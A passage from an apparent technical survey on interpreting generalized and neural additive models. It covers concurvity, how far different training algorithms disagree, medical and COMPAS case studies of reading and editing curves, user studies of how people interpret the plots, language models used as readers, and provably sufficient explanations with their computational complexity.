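Siems and colleagues prove that concurvity cannot occur among terms that are all uncorrelated. Such terms cannot cancel one another out, but several different sets of uncorrelated terms may still fit the data equally well. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical, take the values −7, −1, 1 and 7 equally often, and the score should be 2x₁. These two curves have a correlation of exactly zero:

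| Value of both features | Curve for x₁ | Curve for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −2 | −12 | −14 |
| −1 | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | 14 |

One curve dips and then rises, the other rises and then falls, and neither resembles the straight line they add up to. Siems and colleagues' plots for identical features have a similar flaw, since the penalised terms are uncorrelated but clearly still depend on each other. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* reports the same problem for two features with a correlation of 0.9, and suggests penalising every kind of dependence instead of correlation alone. Such a penalty would rule out the curves in the table but would not determine which feature to keep.

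A deeper objection is that the true terms may be correlated. Suppose the risk is x₁ + x₂, where the features are on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.9. The correct model then has a high penalty. If the curves are straight lines, the only way to reduce the penalty to zero is to drop a feature. The slope of the remaining feature rises from 1 to 1.9 because it also stands in for the dropped one, and the model still explains 95 percent of the variance. A reader would conclude that one feature has no effect and the other has almost twice its real effect.

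Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a general version of this point for models that add a term for an image to a term for other variables. For example, forcing the image term to be uncorrelated with age removes the part of its effect that age could predict. Some of the removed effect may be real, since age-related changes in the brain can affect the risk of disease.

Accuracy also does not reliably identify the feature that acts directly. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* uses artificial data with seven features, in which the outcome depends directly on x₁, x₅ and x₆, and x₅ is the square of x₃ plus a little noise. A NAM given the three correct features had a typical error of 0.528. Replacing x₅ with x₃ raised the error to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between repeated runs (about 0.01). Siems and colleagues trained their penalised NAM on the same kind of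 data with all seven features. It gave the correct three the highest importance, but x₂, which has no direct effect, was close behind at 0.070, compared with 0.088 for x₅.

### Nine algorithms on the same data

The choice of training algorithm can matter as much as the random start. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained nine kinds of GAM on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, ranging in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions. They tuned each algorithm separately and repeated the training on five random splits. The nine did not include NAMs but covered the main alternatives, including smooth splines and several ways of building curves from trees.

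The table shows six of them. Accuracy is the area under the ROC curve. The last two columns are explained below.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, ten datasets | Accuracy, COMPAS | Feature density | Recovery of known curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.866 | 0.743 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| EBM, best feature first | 0.862 | 0.745 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Boosted stumps (XGBoost) | 0.866 | 0.745 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Smooth splines | 0.865 | 0.743 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
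| FLAM (flat steps, few jumps) | 0.864 | 0.742 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.727 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

On the COMPAS data, where the task was to predict reoffending, the first five differed by at most 0.003, while each one's results varied by about 0.015 between splits. Yet the splines showed a strong effect of race, and the second version of the EBM showed almost none. For length of stay, FLAM's curve was flat, while the splines showed risk rising steeply.

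The two EBMs are the most informative pair to compare because they differ only in the order in which they use the features. The standard EBM cycles through the features, adding a small tree for each, so correlated features each account for part of their shared effect. The greedy version always adds a tree for the feature that reduces the error most, so a strong feature can account for most of the shared effect before a weaker, correlated one is used. On both the COMPAS and the income data, the standard EBM showed clear effects of race and sex, while the greedy version showed little or none. A flat curve for race is therefore poor evidence that race has no influence on a model's predictions, since other features may carry the same information.

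Chang and colleagues measure this tendency with feature density. They remove every curve from a trained model, leaving only its constant, then add the curves back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and record how quickly the error falls. A low density means that a few features account for most of the drop in error.

They argue that low density can harm small groups. On the income data, the greedy EBM's loss was 5.3 percent higher than the standard EBM's overall, but 7.1 and 19.1 percent higher for two groups of about 300 people each. On the COMPAS data, its loss was 6.5 percent higher for Asian defendants and 2.3 percent lower for Native Americans, but these differences are weak evidence either way because the groups contained only 31 and 11 people.

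Since the true curves in real data are unknown, Chang and colleagues also kept the real features but generated new outcomes from trained GAMs of five kinds, whose curves they knew. Each algorithm tended to recover the curves best when a model of its own kind had generated the outcomes. The last column of the table gives each algorithm's worst result across the five generators, averaged over six datasets, where 100 would mean that it always came closest to the true curves. No algorithm scored much above 50. Splines had the largest gap between their rank on accuracy and their rank on recovering the curves.

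Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs, partly because they count high feature density as an advantage, but FLAM recovered known curves slightly better than any of the tree methods. The study also doesn't separate two causes of disagreement between curves. Some curves differ because models can divide an effect among correlated features in many ways, and others because splines cannot make sudden jumps.

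*The Quadrilateral Loss* reports a more reassuring result. Four ways of fitting an additive model to the California data, including a NAM and boosted stumps, produced similar curves wherever data were plentiful. Di Cecco at first takes this as evidence that the data determine the curves, but then notes that average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. For such features, he writes, the methods agree partly because they share a bias toward smooth curves. He also offers a practical rule that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished training. This rule fails under concurvity, because x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ both fit the two bureaus' data perfectly.

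### What repeated training and error bands miss

Plotting the curves from many training runs shows only the solutions that training tends to reach, which may be a small part of all those that fit the data. NAM training, for instance, penalises the squared output of each curve. In the credit-bureau example, this penalty is five times as large for 3x₁ − x₂ as for x₁ + x₂, because 3² + 1² = 10 and 1² + 1² = 2. A hundred runs could therefore all settle near x₁ + x₂, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the data rule out other solutions.

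Averaging the runs can produce a model that none of them learned. If half of them learn 2x₁ and the other half learn 2x₂, the average is x₁ + x₂.

Bouchiat and colleagues' Bayesian NAMs treat the uncertainty about each curve separately, which makes their error bands too narrow under concurvity. In a linear model with two features and no prior assumptions, this method understates the variance of each slope by the factor 1/(1 − ρ²), the same factor as in Pfeuffer and colleagues' limit. At a correlation of 0.9, the error bands would be less than half as wide as they should be.

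*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by computing Bayesian uncertainty for each model in an ensemble and adding the variation between models. This should catch cases where runs divide an effect differently. But it still produces a separate uncertainty band for each curve, which cannot show how the curves depend on one another.

### Looking at all the good models

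Another approach is to study all the models whose loss is close to the best, called the Rashomon set, rather than look for a single model. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes near-optimal models that make different predictions from those that rely on different features. Concurvity produces the second kind, which comparing predictions on the existing data would not reveal. The paper notes that finding the whole set is generally intractable for neural networks, so researchers study only the models that their training procedures reach.

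*Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) approximates the whole set of good models for simpler GAMs, whose curves are step functions. If the positions of the steps are fixed, a list of step heights describes each model, and the good models form a single region without holes or dents. Zhong and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside this region. Joining two neighbouring steps is equivalent to slicing the ellipsoid with a plane, which gives a smaller ellipsoid, so they can explore many simpler models without starting again.

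They use the ellipsoid to calculate the lowest and highest importance that each feature has in any good model. A feature matters in every good model if its minimum is high, and in none if its maximum is low. These ranges are easy to misread when features are correlated. For the two credit bureaus, both minimums would be at or near zero because a good model can leave out either one, even though it needs at least one of them.

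Users can also search the set for a model that meets a condition, such as a curve that never falls. The lender could use this condition to exclude 3x₁ − x₂, since missed payments should not lower the risk. That would still leave x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂, and choosing among them takes knowledge that is not in the data, such as which bureau is more reliable. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* therefore recommends giving experts several good models to choose from when the aim is to understand the data. For automating a decision, it says a single model may be enough if that model behaves predictably.

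## Reading the curves: pneumonia, intensive care and reoffending

Even when the data determine the shape of a curve, someone still has to interpret it. The best-known example comes from a large research project in the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which learned if-then rules, had produced the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

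*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home could send home patients with asthma, even though their lower death rate depended on intensive care.

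The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in a network, but worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. For instance, if pregnant women also received special care, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

### What the pneumonia curves revealed

Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features and 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. They trained a GA²M, built from small decision trees, on 9,847 of the patients. Its 56 terms were a curve for each feature and ten heat maps. On the remaining patients, its area under the ROC curve was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here.

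The new model also gave patients with asthma a lower risk, as well as patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s researchers' fear of undiscovered patterns was reasonable. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they had missed the chest pain pattern because their rule-based system learned no rules about chest pain.

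The asthma curve, though, shows only the lower risk. None of the 46 features records treatment or admission to intensive care, so the model could not have shown the reason for it, and Caruana and colleagues state their explanation without testing it on these data. Caruana's slides for a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), give a further reason, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Early care and intensive care would produce the same curve, and readers who knew nothing about asthma would have had no reason to question it.

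Some of the other curves reflect record-keeping more than disease. Heart rate is recorded as 0 for 91 percent of patients, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model had no examples to learn from in that range. The curve is nearly flat there, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that those rates are equally safe.

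The age curve is flat until 50 and climbs steeply from 66 to 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They admit they cannot distinguish such causes from overfitting, correlated features or interactions. They suspect a dip above age 100 is not real, because the data include very few people that old.

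### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues propose that an expert either delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the model adds its terms together, neither change affects any other curve.

Deleting the term makes the model treat asthma as irrelevant, which still understates the risk if asthma is dangerous without intensive treatment. Redrawing the term requires an estimate of that danger, which the data can hardly provide when most patients with asthma received the extra care. Other features, such as wheezing, may also carry part of the same pattern, which would remain after the edit.

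The usual accuracy test also would not show whether a repair had worked. The patients in the test set received the same care as those in the training set, so a model that correctly raised the risk for asthma would normally score worse. Caruana and colleagues report no results for an edited model. Judging such a model would require evidence about what happens to patients with asthma who do not get intensive care.

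Whether the curve needs repair depends on its use. In slides from another talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict deaths under the care that patients receive, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

The same slides correct the dip above age 100 by forcing the age curve never to fall. That edit is easier to defend because it affects few patients and the data there were sparse. *GAM Changer* (2021) offers interactive software for making such edits.

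Reviewing every term is harder in a large model. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Since nobody could check that many plots, they showed the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most. For one patient, all six were drugs, several of them used in chemotherapy, and together they added 1.54 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. Caruana and colleagues interpreted this as a cancer that was not responding to treatment, but stressed that this was their own inference and not an output of the model. These lists help explain a high score, but they would not expose another error like the asthma one, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk would rank at the bottom and not be shown.

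### Drops and dips in intensive care

Agarwal and colleagues read their NAM's curves in the same way. The model predicts deaths in intensive care from 17 features in the MIMIC-II records. They write that they validated its behaviour with a doctor, but in their detailed commentary they mention medical confirmation for only one curve, which has no jump. The table lists the patterns that needed explaining.

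| Feature | Pattern | Explanation offered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | Lower risk | AIDS is more treatable than many other reasons for intensive care | Doctors thought it probably correct |
| Oxygen ratio (how well oxygen passes from air to blood) | Sudden drop at 332 | Missing values had been replaced by the average, 332 | Inspection of the data |
| Bilirubin | Drop above 50 | Dialysis and other critical care | Researchers' belief |
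| Urea | Drop above 175 | Dialysis | Researchers' belief |
| Systolic blood pressure | Risk rises towards 175, 200 and 225, then falls slightly | Doctors begin stronger treatment at these levels | Researchers' belief |
| Bilirubin | Dip near 35 | None | Left for further study |
| Carbon dioxide | Dip at 37 | None | Left for further study |

The explanation for the oxygen ratio is the most secure because anyone with the data can check it. Most patients never had the ratio measured, often because they seemed healthy, so the curve drops to a healthy person's risk at the value that stands for "not measured". Agarwal and colleagues use this as a general test. If a curve jumps at a feature's average towards the risk level of healthy patients, the likely cause is values filled in for missing measurements.

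The explanations based on treatment are plausible but weaker. Effective treatment would produce a drop in risk above a threshold, but so would a small number of unusual patients. Comparing the treatment records of patients just above and just below each threshold would test these explanations directly, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

Like the asthma curve, the AIDS curve shows a serious illness lowering the predicted risk because of how patients came to be in the data. Researchers accepted the AIDS curve but wanted to repair the asthma curve. The AIDS curve is acceptable if the model only has to predict who dies, because among people already in intensive care, those admitted for AIDS may really be less likely to die than those admitted for something else. If a hospital used the model's scores to decide who could safely leave intensive care, the AIDS curve would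 need the same scrutiny as the asthma curve.

### Deleting the race curve

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a NAM to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. Its race curve gave Black defendants a higher risk than white or Asian defendants. They take this as a sign that the data may be racially biased, and propose setting the curve to zero after training. They expect the edited model to be less accurate but possibly fairer, though they do not report how it performed.

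They advise against leaving race out from the start, because the model would then attribute the effect of race to correlated features. A small example supports this advice. Suppose two equally large groups, coded r = 0 and r = 1, average one and three prior arrests respectively, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The outcome is 0.5r + 0.4x plus noise, where x is the number of prior arrests, and we fit a linear model by least squares.

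| Model | Formula | Gap between the groups' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with race | 0.5r + 0.4x | 1.30 |
| Race deleted after training | 0.4x | 0.80 |
| Trained without race | 0.525x | 1.05 |

When the model is trained without race, the weight on arrests rises from 0.4 to 0.525 because arrests partly stand in for group membership. Deleting race after training keeps the weight at 0.4 and leaves a smaller gap between the groups, but 0.80 of the original 1.30 remains because the groups differ in prior arrests. If those arrests partly reflect heavier policing of one group, the edited model still penalises members of that group for being policed more heavily.

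The benefit of the edit also depends on how training happened to divide the shared effect. In one of the EBMs that Chang and colleagues trained on the COMPAS data, the race curve was already almost flat, so deleting it would barely change the model's predictions. Comparing the groups' average scores and error rates before and after the edit would show more about the edit's effect than the curve does.

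The race curve also averages over men and women, whose curves differed when Agarwal and colleagues fitted them separately. The men's race curve looked much like the original, which is unsurprising because men make up 81 percent of the data. The women's curve was lower for Black defendants and higher for white and Hispanic defendants than the men's. The evidence for separate curves is thin, since they raised the area under the ROC curve for women only from 0.716 to 0.723, and results varied by about 0.02 between splits. But if the difference is real, the single race curve described women poorly, and deleting it would have corrected their scores by the wrong amounts.

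### How well doctors and data scientists read the plots

All these readings came from people who build additive models professionally. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested whether doctors could read such models too. They trained a GA²M on intensive-care records to predict deaths in hospital, and kept 34 curves and 34 heat maps. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital watched a ten-minute introduction, then reviewed eight of these plots. A panel that included doctors had chosen four plots that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

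The doctors correctly judged 83 percent of yes-or-no statements about the plots, such as "a respiratory rate of 35 carries a lower risk than a rate of 30". Guessing would give about 50 percent. They typically rated their confidence as "certain". Surprisingly, heat maps caused no more errors than curves, although the doctors complained that many heat maps showed only a weak signal.

They also had to decide which plots to keep in the model, and their agreement was barely better than chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement and attribute it to different standards, since some doctors kept doubtful plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched their knowledge. This is a serious problem for editing, because the asthma repair depends on experts recognising a bad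 curve, and with these doctors the final model would have depended on who reviewed it. The study, with twelve doctors and eight plots, was too small to show how common such disagreement is. The doctors also worked alone, whereas a hospital could have them discuss each plot.

Correlated features made the review even harder. The model had curves for a patient's total coma score and for the scores that make up the total. Hegselmann and colleagues note that doctors must interpret such curves together, which defeats the purpose of having one plot per feature.

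Data scientists know more about models, but they can still read too much into a plot. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems in a dataset on income and asked eleven data scientists to explore it, six with a GAM and five with SHAP plots of a black box. One problem resembled the one with the oxygen ratio in MIMIC-II. For a tenth of the people with high incomes, the researchers had replaced the true age with the average, 38, so the predictions spiked at that age. Only four of the eleven questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

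Only one participant noticed that three of the job categories were the same category under different names, and three noticed that two features recorded the same information about education. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Yet participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

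A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and models. Those who saw GAM plots answered more questions correctly than those who saw SHAP plots, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. The two tools explained different models, though about equally accurate ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. Only 1.9 percent of participants across both tools could accurately describe what the score axis showed in the single-feature plots, and almost half did not understand it at all.

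For about half of the participants, Kaur and colleagues also rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the difference was larger with GAM plots than with SHAP plots. But they were about as willing to deploy the model as those who saw the correct plots. Overall, about two thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use. More experienced participants tended to give lower ratings.

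Later papers sometimes cite only the favourable part of these results. *NODE-GAM* (2021) cites Kaur and colleagues' study as evidence that people can interpret GAMs, and mentions the higher accuracy and confidence but not the misplaced trust. The higher confidence is a doubtful advantage because so few people can explain the axis.

More recent studies are also small. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects bike rentals. They got 54 percent right with CALM's separate curves for different conditions and 34 percent with a GA²M's curve and heat maps. The study did not balance the order in which people saw the two models, so practice may account for part of the difference.

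In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 23 data scientists use SHAP, without an additive model for comparison. Novices answered 81 percent of questions correctly and experts 74 percent, with similar confidence. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so the gap could easily be chance, but the result doesn't support the hope that experience alone makes people read explanations accurately. The researchers also had to discard their first round of recruits, most of whom knew less than their test scores suggested and were using generative AI during the sessions.

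### Language models as readers

Additive models work well with language models because each curve is short enough to write out as a list of numbers. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one curve at a time in this form. It read 64 of 75 values correctly, found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves and recognised 11 of the 12 monotonic curves (those that only rise or only fall). It also wrongly called 9 of 50 other curves monotonic, though most of those 9 nearly were. Language models have improved greatly since then, and a few lines of code can do all three tasks without error.

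Interpreting the asthma curve required medical knowledge, which a language model might be able to supply. When shown a curve from the pneumonia data, GPT-4 wrote that the risk of death falls at very high levels of creatinine, although high levels usually indicate worse health. It wrote that the data might include too few such patients, or that these patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful. However, published papers had already described the pneumonia data and its treatment effects, so GPT-4 may have been repeating a known explanation, and nobody checked which of its two explanations was right.

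Bordt and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 based its descriptions on the curves or on prior knowledge. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4 then wrote that being male raised the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive. Many of Kaur and colleagues' participants did worse with rearranged plots. In a second test, Bordt and colleagues turned every curve of a model of iris flowers upside down, and GPT-4's description changed to match. They still call the evidence from these simple experiments far from conclusive.

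Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, point out that earlier work used language models to flag suspicious effects in additive models without testing whether the effects were real. They ran such a test on ordinary neural networks, using simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In the data for one network, they lowered the recorded death rate of women over 65 who worked as farmers, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when families take dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra, with a tool for running calculations, identified this group in all six attempts. Across the experiments, access to a network's predictions alone worked as well as access to its weights.

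This weakens the pneumonia researchers' argument for rejecting neural networks, since an auditor could find a hidden problem without being able to read the model. Here a black box even had an advantage over a NAM, because the distortion affected only female farmers over 65, an interaction among three features. A NAM would have spread it over three curves as a slightly lower risk for women, for farmers and for older people, and no reader could have identified the group from those curves.

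Liu and Yang's success may not carry over to real hospitals, because they used simulated data with one planted distortion and told the language model what kind of problem to look for. A well-designed search program without a language model did as well on this task as the other GPT models they tested. Finding the group also does not explain the pattern, because the network would have made the same predictions if these women really had survived more often. Someone would still have to check the death records.

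## Proving which features settle a neural additive model's decision

A lender may want to know which of an applicant's features were enough to settle a decision, so that no plausible change in the others could have reversed it. A list of a NAM's contributions is not enough to work this out, because it gives each contribution only at the applicant's own values, and the answer depends on how far the contributions could fall at other values. For example, a feature that added nothing may lie next to a steep drop in its curve, so a small change in it could lower the score more than a small change in a feature that added 2 points but lies on a flat stretch.

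A set of features is a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their values in the given case keeps the decision the same, however the other features vary within stated bounds. Usually, each free feature can move by up to ε in either direction. The full set of features is always sufficient, so researchers look for small sets.

Suppose a NAM approves a loan if the score is at least 0, and an applicant scores 4. Within the bounds, changes in income could lower the score by at most 4, changes in debt by at most 2, and changes in account age and credit use by at most 1 each. Because the score is a sum, these drops add up, and the decision holds as long as the drops of the free features total no more than 4. The usual greedy method goes through the features one at a time and frees each one if the decision still holds. The result depends on the order:

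| Feature | Largest drop | Freed in the order listed? | Freed with the smallest drops first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | Yes (total 4) | No (total would be 8) |
| Debt | 2 | No (total would be 6) | Yes (total 4) |
| Account age | 1 | No (total would be 5) | Yes (total 2) |
| Credit use | 1 | No (total would be 5) | Yes (total 1) |

If the method tries the features in the order listed, it frees only income and leaves an explanation of three features. When it starts with the smallest drops, it frees those three and leaves only income. Both explanations are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make them insufficient. Only the second is cardinally minimal, meaning that no sufficient explanation has fewer features.

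Sorting the drops by size always finds a smallest explanation for an additive model. If the three smallest drops added up to more than 4, any other three would too, so no three features could all be freed. In an ordinary network, the effect of freeing one feature depends on which others are free, so there are no fixed drops to sort.

### Bounding, sorting and halving

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. The hard part is finding the size of each drop without missing a dip in the curve. They use a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output for every input in a range. A simple verifier passes the range through the network layer by layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 2, its output lies between 0 and 2. Bounds computed this way always contain the true output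 but are often too wide, so the verifier used in the experiments, α-β-CROWN, computes tighter bounds and splits the problem into smaller cases until it can decide whether the statement is true.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Bound each drop. The verifier finds an interval that contains the curve's lowest value within the bounds, then tests whether the whole curve stays above the interval's midpoint. If it does, the lowest value is in the upper half, and otherwise it is in the lower half. Each test halves the interval, and the tests for different features can run at the same time.
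2. Sort the features. Once the intervals for different features no longer overlap, their order is certain and the halving can stop, even though the exact drops are still unknown.
3. Search the sorted list. The verifier tests whether fixing the half of the features with the largest drops is sufficient. If so, the algorithm tries fewer, and if not, it tries more. With 23 features, this takes about five tests.

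The drops must be sorted before the search. If they were listed as 1, 4, 1 and 2, the search would find that the total passes 4 at the second feature and would free only the first, even though the third and fourth could be free as well.

Bassan and colleagues describe the number of verifier queries as logarithmic, while Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, a later paper from an overlapping group, call the same method linear. They count different things. After the sorting, the search needs a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The sorting takes more halvings the closer two drops are, about 20 if they differ by a millionth of the starting interval. With one processor per feature, these halvings can run in parallel for all the features.

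But two drops could be even closer. The only general limit comes from the number of digits in the model's weights, because each halving settles one binary digit of the answer. In the worst case, the total therefore grows linearly with the size of the stored model. Bassan and colleagues found that trained models were far from this worst case. The finest precision they needed was about 10⁻⁸, and with some shortcuts, three queries per feature were often enough. In a test with two nearly identical networks, each tenfold reduction in the difference between them added about five seconds.

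### Smaller explanations, and plots that mislead

They tested the algorithm on standard NAMs for three datasets: breast tumours, loan repayment and HELOC (records on home-equity credit lines). Free features could move by 0.5 on a normalised scale, or by 0.01 for the tumour dataset. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to find one.

| Method | Breast cancer (30 features) | Loan repayment (20 features) | HELOC (23 features) |
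|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting and halving | 4.0, 36 seconds | 3.8, 133 seconds | 5.6, 318 seconds |
| Greedy, in the order listed | 16.6, 635 seconds | 12.4, 474 seconds | 15.6, 146 seconds |
| Greedy, least sensitive feature first | 16.3, 637 seconds | 3.8, 408 seconds | 9.5, 250 seconds |

The new algorithm's explanations are the smallest possible, so the greedy methods could at best match them. On the loan data, the greedy method came very close when it used a sensible order. On HELOC, the new algorithm was slower than both greedy versions. Most of the greedy runs on the tumour data probably reached the 600-second time limit before they had freed every feature they could, which exaggerates the difference in size there.

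A reader could try to do the same by eye, by finding each curve's lowest point within the bounds and adding up the drops. This can fail when a plot shows only sampled points, as the 250-point plots described earlier do. In an example from Bassan and colleagues, the plotted curves of all features except one appear to stay positive, so fixing that one feature seems to guarantee a positive decision. Between the sampled points, however, another feature's curve dips far enough to reverse the decision.

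They also measured the problem by replacing every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Sampling took only five to seven seconds per case and gave smaller explanations, averaging 2.7 features on the loan data and 3.0 on HELOC. But the verifier could confirm only 31 percent of these explanations on the loan data and 25 percent on HELOC. Since the averages are below the proven minimums, many of the explanations must have been too small. Hidden dips may not be the only cause. The search step tests combinations of values for ten or more free features, and a thousand points cover very few of these combinations, although they cover a single curve closely.

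A proof of sufficiency holds only for the stated bounds. On HELOC, the average explanation grew from 2.8 features to 5.6 when the permitted change rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The bounds also let each feature vary separately, so the proof covers combinations that never occur, such as a total score that does not match its parts. An explanation may therefore include features that would be unnecessary if only realistic changes were considered.

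The proof also applies to only one model, because models with the same predictions can have different sufficient explanations. In the example of the two credit bureaus that always agree, suppose the lender flags anyone with a score of at least 1. A borrower has one missed payment at each bureau, and each number could vary between 0 and 2. The models x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ both give this borrower a score of 2. In the first model, either bureau's number alone settles the decision. In the second, only the first bureau's number does, because if only the second is fixed, the score could fall to −1.

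### Which questions are easy for additive models

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied how hard it is to answer several kinds of questions about additive models. They sort the questions into standard complexity classes:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
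- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" in polynomial time.
- coNP contains those in which it can check a proposed proof of a "no", such as a change to the free features that reverses the decision.
- Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could also query a solver for NP problems.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", where a computer can check one choice against one response in polynomial time.
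- #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. None of the hard problems below has a polynomial-time method unless P equals NP. Even if P does not equal NP, they might not require exponential time, since some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential.

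The table shows most of the results. "Listed values" means each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, such as job categories. The other columns cover continuous features and whole numbers from a very large range.

| Question | Listed values, any curves | Other inputs, spline curves | Other inputs, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
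| What is the smallest sufficient set? | P | P | coNP-hard |
| How few features must change to reverse the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this feature irrelevant to every decision? | coNP-complete | P if continuous, coNP-complete if whole numbers | coNP-complete |
| What are the exact SHAP values of a numerical prediction? | P | P | #P-complete |
| What are the exact SHAP values of a yes-or-no decision? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

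The first three rows depend on how hard it is to find the highest and lowest points of a curve. If a feature's possible values are listed, a program can try them all. Twenty features with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, but they need only 200 evaluations because the program can check each feature separately. A cubic spline consists of simple pieces, and a formula gives the lowest point of each.

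The proofs in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* show why the lowest point of a neural network's curve can be hard to find even when the network has only one input. A deep ReLU network can split one number into its binary digits and treat each digit as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question. A number with 30 binary digits can encode about a billion sets of answers, and the network can give each set a different output. Finding the lowest output can then be as hard as solving a difficult logic puzzle.

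The networks in a standard NAM are small enough to analyze without a general-purpose verifier. With ReLU layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, a curve has at most 65 × 65 × 33 straight pieces, or about 139,000, and its lowest point is at the end of one of them. A program could list the pieces, find each curve's lowest point directly, and then add up the drops to get the smallest sufficient set. The verifier is more useful for deeper networks and for terms with several inputs.

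Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz place EBMs in the same category as NAMs, which is hard to reconcile with how EBMs normally work. An ordinary tree that uses one feature compares it with thresholds, so the sum of many such trees is a step function with at most one jump per threshold. A program can find the function's lowest value by checking each step. The smallest sufficient set should therefore be easy to find for ordinary EBMs.

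The problem in the fourth row is hard even with listed values, because a feature is irrelevant only if the other contributions never bring the score close enough to the decision line for that feature to change the decision. Checking this is like working out whether some of the coins in a handful add up to a particular amount. The check is easy with continuous features and spline curves, because the sum of the other contributions takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so only those two need checking.

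### Why SHAP values are harder for decisions

The last two rows differ because of the step that turns a score into a decision. When the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value in an additive score is the height of its curve minus the curve's average. If the feature's values are listed, computing this takes one pass through them, regardless of the other features.

The output of a yes-or-no decision is 0 or 1, so the same change in a feature may have no effect in one case and reverse the decision in another, depending on the other features. To compute a feature's exact SHAP value, a program has to count the combinations of the other features that put the score close enough to the decision threshold for a change in this feature to reverse the decision. Forty yes-or-no features have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

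Rounding the model's numbers can help. If every contribution is a whole number from −100 to 100, the total of 40 contributions lies between −4,000 and 4,000. A program can add the features one at a time and record how many combinations produce each of the 8,001 possible totals. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz call such methods pseudo-polynomial because they are fast only if the model's numbers are not too large or precise. Users can also avoid the problem by computing SHAP values for a classifier's score, which is as easy as computing them for a numerical prediction.

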